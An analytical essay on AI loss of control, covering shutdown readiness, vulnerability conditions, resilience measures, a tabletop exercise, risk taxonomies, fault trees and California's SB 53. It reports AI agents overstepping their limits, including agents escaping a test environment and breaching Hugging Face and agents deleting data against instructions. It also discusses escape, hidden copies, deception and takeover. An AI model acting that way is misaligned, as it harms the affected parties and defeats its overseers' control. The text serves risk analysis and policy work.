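People can have a working off switch and not use it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they advised that this was unnecessary. OpenAI was able to correct that judgement later, but a similar mistake would be unrecoverable if, for instance, the system had gained control of the equipment that carried out shutdown orders.

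The will to act can also depend on whether several governments agree. If a shutdown works only when ten countries take part, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%. Countries that profit from the system may want to wait for stronger evidence, while the system continues to spread.

Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability" before such a failure, in which an AI system already has, or could obtain, what it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst such as a malfunction is missing. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to give AI more authority, and that it is then highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They recommend keeping the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, emergency plans and limits on deployment.

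Because the threat is perennial, a catalyst has to be avoided every year, indefinitely. If the chance of a catalyst is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is only about 37%, and it keeps falling after that. But this assumes that people never get better at preventing one. If they halved the annual chance every ten years, they would have about an 82% chance of avoiding a catalyst permanently. So the claim that a threat is almost inevitable depends on the risk falling too slowly. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect this of the risk from pure malfunctions, since it is hard to guarantee in advance that a complex system will never break down.

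Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, describes a similar state in an essay on when AI systems would seek power. Under his "global vulnerability conditions", people keep their power only if they succeed in restricting AI systems, or if the systems choose not to seize power when they have a real chance of success. He distinguishes these from local vulnerability, in which a system could do something its developers don't want, such as manipulating its own training, but couldn't take over the world. He considers systems that seek power, while Stix and colleagues also include ordinary breakdowns.

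Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to prevent any single AI system from becoming powerful enough to take over easily, because other capable AI systems would help restrain it. But people would then depend on those other systems, which might cooperate against people or each stop following instructions for its own reasons. He expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to some form of global vulnerability. People could reduce their dependence by giving some of the security work to AI systems that don't pursue long-term goals, or to tools whose behaviour people can check.

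People can be vulnerable to an AI system and still have control over it. A bank with only one guard is vulnerable to that guard, but if he is honest, its money may stay safe for years. The warning signs concern who could still act if the guard turned against the bank. Officials could test whether a shutdown order works when an AI system doesn't cooperate, how long the order takes to have an effect, and whether they can get reliable information without going through the system they might need to stop. If these tests failed repeatedly, or officials kept postponing shutdowns they had agreed to in advance, that would suggest they were losing their authority.

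### Permanent damage and existential catastrophe

Some damage is permanent even if the system that caused it is stopped. If a system helped release a dangerous pathogen, for example, switching it off wouldn't stop the disease.

An AI system's behaviour may give no warning before the system does permanent damage, so people have to check its access. The risk is high when a single command could cause such damage, or when only one safeguard remains. At PocketOS, inspecting the token's permissions could have revealed the danger while everything still appeared normal.

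The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future (2013, quoted in Kasirzadeh). Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Bales). Ord's examples are human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

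Under either definition, the number of deaths doesn't determine whether a disaster is existential. Suppose a pandemic killed half the world's population of eight billion. It would be the worst disaster in history, and no recovery would be possible for the dead or the people who loved them. But if the survivors kept their knowledge and institutions and the population grew by 1% a year, it would return to eight billion in about 70 years, and humanity could still have a long and good future.

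Suppose that a group of AI systems, or a few people who control them, takes over every army, court and communications network without killing anyone. Daily life might change very little at first. But if nobody could ever remove the new rulers, people would have lost the ability to choose their future, as in Ord's example of a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators have eventually died or lost the support of their soldiers. A regime that relied on AI might face neither problem, because software can be copied and AI soldiers might never refuse an order.

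Nobody could be sure at the time that such a regime was permanent. It could make mistakes or split into rival groups, and later generations might find a way to overthrow it. An observer could therefore mistake a very long loss of control for an unrecoverable one. But waiting for certainty could also be a mistake, because people might lose the power to act in the meantime.

Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree about whether such a loss can happen gradually. In a passage she quotes, Ord applies "catastrophe" only to a single decisive event, not to a combination of events that is bad overall. Kasirzadeh argues that this overlooks losses that build up from many smaller harms. The disagreement affects what people prepare for, because an emergency plan triggered by a specific event, such as the unauthorised copying of a model, might never be activated during a slow decline.

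### Making impossible cases extremely costly

Gruetzemacher argues that if people prepare infrastructure and institutions in advance, recovery from some failures could become "extremely costly" rather than "impossible". This approach, which he calls resilience, relies on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get round, so people would not have to outsmart it.

He gives two examples. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. This requirement would be built into the hardware so that software couldn't override it. Large power stations and grids could have physical shutdown controls that nobody could disable over a network, and restarting them could require two people to be present. People could then still cut off the electricity to a system that had escaped onto thousands of computers.

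A second form of resilience, such as emergency food, medicine and backup power, would make shutdowns less harmful. Officials would then have less reason to hesitate before ordering one, so an AI system considering a bid for power could more readily expect them to act. Gruetzemacher notes that this may not deter a system that expects its developers to replace it soon.

Physical shutdown controls could help people stop copies of an AI system that they can't find, provided the copies run on power that people can cut. Food stocks would make it easier to switch off a system that people depend on. Neither measure can reverse permanent damage, so Gruetzemacher also recommends regulating technologies that could cause it, including equipment for engineering biological organisms.

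The proposal relies on people finding every route by which a system could make recovery impossible. If there are 100 such routes and engineers have an independent 99% chance of closing each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains open. A system would have to discover that route and use it before anyone noticed, so incomplete protection could still help a great deal. But the remaining routes might include persuading or threatening the people who hold the shutdown controls, which physical limits don't prevent.

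Gruetzemacher also describes resilience as more politically achievable than slowing AI development. This seems right for emergency food and manual controls, which are useful in many disasters. It is less convincing for authorisation hardware in every robot, because manufacturers in many countries would have to install it. He acknowledges that his examples assume today's secure systems would withstand a superintelligence. He also acknowledges that many measures may do little unless adopted worldwide, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large project. Governments have not acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

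### A shutdown that comes too late

A participant's account of an exercise in Washington, D.C. illustrates an objection to all this. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems rapidly surpass people. When an AI system obviously went rogue, the players shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers. But it took them a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers.

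By the end, most of the players agreed that they had lost. They thought the surviving system would probably find a way to regain power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. The players had also switched off other AI systems that might have opposed it. A shutdown can remove nearly every copy of a system and still fail if one remaining copy is clever enough.

The exercise illustrates how late action and a missed copy can combine, but it isn't evidence that a real system would win, because the players judged the outcome from their own beliefs about what a superintelligence could do. Their judgement holds only if the surviving system remains much cleverer than its opponents. A system hiding on a few computers would have far less computing power than one running in a data centre, so it might have to run slowly or use a smaller model, which would make it less capable.

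Gruetzemacher's proposal could make such a survivor less dangerous even if nobody found it. If robots needed authorisation from people and power stations had manual controls, the system would have fewer ways to use its intelligence to gain power. It would have to rely more on persuading people, which is slower and risks exposing it. This defence works best against a moderately capable system, which might manage to hide but not to manipulate governments for years, and is much weaker against the system the players imagined.

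Keeping some defensive AI systems running would address another problem in the exercise, but it would create the kind of dependence Carlsmith describes as a global vulnerability. A government could reduce this danger by preparing narrow tools in advance, such as programs that search for copied weights but can't control other equipment.

The organisers could test the dispute a little further by repeating the exercise with Gruetzemacher's safeguards in place. If the players still thought they had lost, they would have to say which safeguard the system had defeated and how. Engineers could then examine that step in a real power station or robot, instead of arguing about superintelligence in general.

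## How the risk literature and the law classify these failures

Failures can be divided into those that are extremely costly to recover from and those that are impossible to recover from, but other researchers sort AI failures by cause or by the size of the loss. Lawmakers have had to decide which failures a company must report, so how a failure is classified can have practical effects. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had an AI safety law that required companies to report certain failures, but a state official said the breach did not qualify.

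### Sorting by cause

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified systems by how and when they became dangerous. His scheme has eight cells, shown here with an example of each:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Through the environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A programmer sabotages the software | Designers give the system the wrong goal | People receive a complete AI system from an unknown source | A system improves itself and stops following its built-in rules |
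| After deployment | Hackers alter a safe system | The system misreads a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory | A self-improving system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, an accident caused by excess authority usually belongs under "by mistake, after deployment", along with misheard speech and commands that users haven't thought through. This category doesn't distinguish an agent that can delete only test data from one that can delete a whole company's records. One reason may be that Yampolskiy starts from Nick Bostrom's definition of an AI hazard, in which the threat comes mainly from a program's "cognitive sophistication" rather than from the equipment it can initially use. Most of the danger at PocketOS came from such equipment, a token in a file.

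The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. It belongs in both rows because the agents ran on both an unreleased research model and a public one. Yampolskiy accepts that many problems fit several cells and puts each where it is most likely to occur. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which includes a database of AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

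*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses a larger table. Its rows run from narrow AI, through "young" AI that is somewhat more capable than people, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. Its columns show what kind of agency causes the catastrophe, such as human error, human malice, the AI's own goals or the interaction of several agents.

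Excess-authority accidents belong in the category of risks that combine narrow AI with human error. Examples in this category include an accident in critical infrastructure and a wrong command to a robotic army. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that if power, transport and food production come to depend entirely on computers, a large enough failure could cause famine and the collapse of technological civilisation.

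The scheme covers only catastrophes that cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. The cause of the PocketOS deletion fits this part of the table, but the incident is far too small to count. The scheme therefore can't show how often smaller accidents of the same kind happen, or how often people stop one before it grows.

Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that accidents usually involve errors at several levels, from regulators to operators, but they recommend concentrating prevention on the main contributor. After a self-driving Uber car crashed, for instance, they would have improved its ability to recognise pedestrians. Following the same advice after the PocketOS deletion might have led to a better model. Railway instead delayed deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers whether the next mistake comes from a model or a person.

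### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller events could combine to cause a disaster. An AND gate means every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree for a system that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.

At the top is an AND gate. A catastrophe requires a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over humanity and then to act unsafely. Lower down is an OR gate. Containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers use none, or if the system escapes from whatever they use. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because many of the quantities are too uncertain, but invented ones show how the gates work:

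- AND: if the system has a 10% chance of gaining the advantage and a 30% chance of then acting unsafely, the chance of catastrophe is 10% × 30% = 3%.
- OR: if there is a 20% chance that developers use no containment, and a 25% chance that the system escapes when they do, the chance of failure is 20% + (80% × 25%) = 40%.

Using the wrong gate can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. Barrett and Baum write that containment as a whole fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as though both have to fail. An AND gate is correct if either barrier would be enough by itself. If the limits have a 30% chance of failing and the later containment has an independent 40% chance, there is a 12% chance that both fail and a 58% chance that at least one does.

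The PocketOS deletion does not belong in this tree because no superintelligence was involved, but the method works well for ordinary failures. Suppose the invented shop permanently loses its data only if an agent deletes the live database and something also destroys the backup. If these events are independent and each has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance of both is 0.01%. If one credential gives access to both the database and the backup, the chance of losing both could be close to 1%.

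Engineers call a combination of failures a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the disaster and every failure in it is needed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), finding these combinations is one of the main uses of a fault tree. In the shop, excess authority reduces the combination from two failures to one. The same paper warns that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are often hard to use for prioritizing safety measures.

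Barrett and Baum's tree ends with the catastrophe and has no branch for repairing the damage. People can still use it to learn from a failure they stopped, by recording which events happened and which barrier worked.

### Sorting by the size of the loss

Stix and colleagues began with outcomes, reviewing 130 works and finding 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others involved disasters such as pandemics, war and the failure of critical infrastructure.

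They placed each scenario on a graph of severity and persistence. Severity means how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From the graph they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

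Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They chose the highest threshold in the assessment. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million.

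Because the costs vary so widely, the graph uses a logarithmic scale:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic, with a cost of $1 at 0 and a cost of $550 trillion at 100. The $1.4 billion threshold is at about 62 (100 × 9.146 / 14.740, using base-10 logarithms). The shop's $500,000 database would be at about 39, which looks more than halfway to the threshold, although the threshold is 2,800 times as much money.

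Stix and colleagues found no concrete scenario below the threshold and inferred that researchers don't use "loss of control" for events that small. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which were unlikely to discuss an event as small as a deleted database. The least costly scenario on their graph cost about $30 billion, so the evidence would fit a $20 billion threshold equally well.

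A larger problem is that they used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the second axis adds no information. They argue that severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, though they accept that cost may not be the perfect measure. For other failures the two can differ greatly. Suppose one agent deletes $10 million of data in nine seconds, and another wastes $10 million of computing time over a year because nobody can remove it. Each would score about 47 on both axes, though only the second was hard to interrupt.

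Persistence also doesn't measure whether harm can be repaired. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A deletion that ends within seconds therefore has little persistence, even if nobody can ever restore the data. They do consider repair when describing strict loss of control, a term they reserve for harm from which society could never recover.

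Measuring everything in money can also make a deadly failure look mild. Suppose a malfunction kills 60 people and does $200 million of damage. If an analyst values each life at $10 million, the total loss is $800 million, which is below the threshold for any category worse than deviation.

### The mildest cells in Gruetzemacher's grids

Gruetzemacher sorts failures by what responders would face. For incidents in which people could still regain control, he uses one grid for adversarial systems and another for accidents. Both grids include entrenchment. The adversarial grid adds how capable the system is, and the accident grid adds how fast events move and how tightly the systems are linked.

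| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | Nuisance rogue | ARA swarm: many modest agents that copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices |
| Adversarial, highly capable | Self-exfiltration window: the system has escaped but still relies on computers that people can identify | Rogue AI: a power-seeking system that actively resists control |
| Accidental, slower and less linked | Sub-LOC | Slow capture: people gradually lose the skills and oversight they need |
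| Accidental, faster and more linked | Cascade event: a failure spreads between AI systems too fast for people to oversee | Emergent autonomous dynamics: systems coordinate in ways that look like an attack |

A contained failure most likely falls into one of the two cells without a description. A "nuisance rogue" behaves like an adversary, for example by resisting shutdown, and could do significant harm, but it lacks the ability or access to be seriously hard to contain. In "sub-LOC" (LOC means loss of control), oversight has weakened or a system's autonomy has partly failed, but people have a straightforward way to regain full control.

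The sub-LOC cells fit awkwardly with the rest of the scheme because Gruetzemacher designed the grids for incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly, which by definition excludes sub-LOC. The category is more useful as a lower boundary, below which an incident needs ordinary repair rather than a national emergency plan.

The grids also don't measure authority separately. A nuisance rogue may be easy to contain only because its access is limited. If an engineer gave it administrator access to a company's servers and backups, it could become much harder to contain without becoming any more capable. A failure's speed can also suggest the wrong category. The PocketOS deletion was fast, and the data and backups were tightly linked, but it involved one agent and the failure didn't spread, so it fits sub-LOC better than a cascade event.

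### Definitions of loss of control

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "loss of control". In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, an error a pilot may correct within seconds. Some definitions for AI require the system to be more intelligent than people, which would exclude a moderately capable agent no matter how much damage it did.

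The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Stix and colleagues quote it, counted a situation as loss of control only if AI systems were outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether a situation that people could reverse only with great difficulty would count. The 2026 edition, whose definition Gruetzemacher uses, includes such a situation if regaining control is extremely costly, though what counts as extreme depends on who bears the cost.

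The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets no such condition. It refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the Replit deletion, because the agent changed data after Lemkin had told it not to. Stix and colleagues think this reading is too broad. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which means it has to affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely through the supply chain.

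A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control more broadly still. Its list includes a system acting against its instructions or beyond its intended scope, and ends with unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity". The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely a loss of control is. Unless the closing words limit the whole list, one has already happened, because the PocketOS deletion qualifies.

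Other definitions focus on effects. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes people no longer having control over "an AI system and its impacts". At the invented shop, the engineer had regained control of the agent by 14:20 but not of the emails it had triggered. The Institute for Security and Technology describes models exceeding their authorised limits so far that an operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. That description could apply to PocketOS during the nine seconds of the deletion, even though the agent wasn't resisting anyone.

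Gruetzemacher reports that Whittlestone and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed another definition of loss of control in 2026. Its components are misalignment, corrigibility (how far a system allows people to correct it or shut it down) and empowerment. Excess authority would fit under empowerment, because a broad credential gives power even to a clumsy system. But if misalignment is always necessary, an agent that confuses two addresses can't cause a loss of control, however much damage it does. Investigators would then have to know why an agent acted before they could classify the incident.

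Chin and colleagues criticise earlier work for discussing loss of control without first defining control. They name four things that people or organisations need to have it:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts.

This list helps show what went wrong on the human side. Knight Capital's staff saw the unwanted trades but could not decide what to do, while Summer Yue decided at once but could not intervene from her phone. People lost control in both cases even though the program had not gained it.

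### What California requires companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these incidents include:

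- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round safety controls.

According to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident involving, for example, loss of control or crimes that a model commits autonomously.

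The law's emphasis on harm works much like an exception for failures that people have stopped, though the law has no such exception. If an agent escapes and its developer shuts it down before it injures anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the loss of control itself. The deception category, by contrast, doesn't require an injury.

The July breach did serious damage to Hugging Face but fell far short of these limits. In the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed this narrower law instead. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that this was a mistake.

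The PocketOS deletion falls outside the reporting duty for another reason. Crane and Railway knew what had happened, but the duty applies to developers of frontier models, not to their customers. Members of the public may also report a critical safety incident but don't have to, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

A report has to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include how people stopped the system or whether they removed the cause, so other companies may learn little about containment even from a complete report.

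The public may learn even less. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't obtain the incident reports through public records requests. The reports go to the governor and the legislature, and companies' trade secrets may be removed first. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on the incidents reported to it.

Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could mention a stopped failure in these summaries as evidence about a larger danger, but only if it recognises that connection.

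Limiting reports to serious harm can hide a growing problem. Suppose developers' agents escape from tests 200 times in a year, and people stop 99% of the escapes before they cause reportable harm. The state receives two reports. The next year there are 400 escapes and people stop 99.5% of them, so the state again receives two reports, even though escapes have doubled and safety depends much more on people stopping them.

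OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen its AI safety laws. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover behaviour like the July breach, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find.

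OpenAI disclosed the July attack the day after it learned that its agents were responsible, so a duty to report such breaches would not have sped up the disclosure. A duty to report when agents escape a test environment might have helped more. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a 15-day deadline would have required a report by about 10 June, a month before the agents stole Hugging Face's secrets.

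### Four cases compared

The next table applies these schemes to four cases. The first two are the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face breach.

In the third case, which is invented, a publicly released agent with an unintended goal copies itself to thousands of company computers. It does $5 billion of damage but injures nobody, and responders remove every copy within three months. In the fourth, AI systems permanently take over every government without killing anyone or destroying any property.

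Most of the placements are inferences from the wording of each scheme. For the definitions, "yes" means the case counts as a loss of control, and for SB 53 it means the developer has to report it.

| Scheme | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face breach | Spreading but removable system | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, after deployment | By mistake, before and after deployment | By mistake, after deployment | Depends on how it began |
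| Barrett and Baum | Outside the tree | Outside the tree | Outside the tree | Not a catastrophe in itself |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human error with narrow AI, but too small | Too small | Too small | Only if it ends civilisation |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Probably deviation | Bounded, at about 66 | Out of scope, closest to strict |
| Gruetzemacher | Sub-LOC | Nuisance rogue or sub-LOC | ARA swarm | Impossible to recover from |
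| AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if read literally | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | No, if it was a mistake | Depends on the agents' goals | Yes, if it resists correction | Yes, if the systems are misaligned |
| SB 53 | No | No, according to the state | Yes | Unclear |

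Yampolskiy puts the deletion and the spreading system in the same cell because both come from mistakes, though one disrupted a small company for a weekend and the other cost $5 billion. That grouping may be useful for preventing failures, since both cases call for better testing before release, but people planning an emergency response need to separate them.

The schemes differ most over permanent disempowerment. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not catastrophic in itself. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method. California's law is based on injuries and damage, so a bloodless takeover might have to be reported only if the systems had deceived their developer. The two AI Safety Reports clearly cover such a takeover because their criterion is who has control rather than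 how many people have died.

The Hugging Face breach is hard to classify because its classification could change as people learned more. On 12 July, the people who could have switched off the agents didn't know about the attack, so there was arguably no clear path to regaining control. By 20 July, there obviously was one. Responders and regulators have to decide how to treat an incident before they know how much harm it will do.

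A law could instead base the duty to report on a fact the company can establish early, such as whether its agent entered another organisation's systems without permission. The July breach would then have been reportable even if Hugging Face had locked the agents out within an hour.
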